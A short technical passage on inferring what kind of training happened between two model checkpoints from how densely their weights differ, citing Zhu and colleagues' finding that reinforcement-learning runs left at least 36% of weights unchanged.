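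When the starting checkpoint is known, a dense change is more informative than a sparse one. If nearly all the stored weights differ, a typical RL run is unlikely to be the only training between the two checkpoints, since every RL run in Zhu and colleagues' table left at least 36% of the weights unchanged. A high learning rate or a much longer run could still produce such a change. A sparse change suggests that training moved most weights very little, which is compatible with RL, DPO, rejection sampling or gentle SFT. An investigator would need training logs or data to tell these apart.
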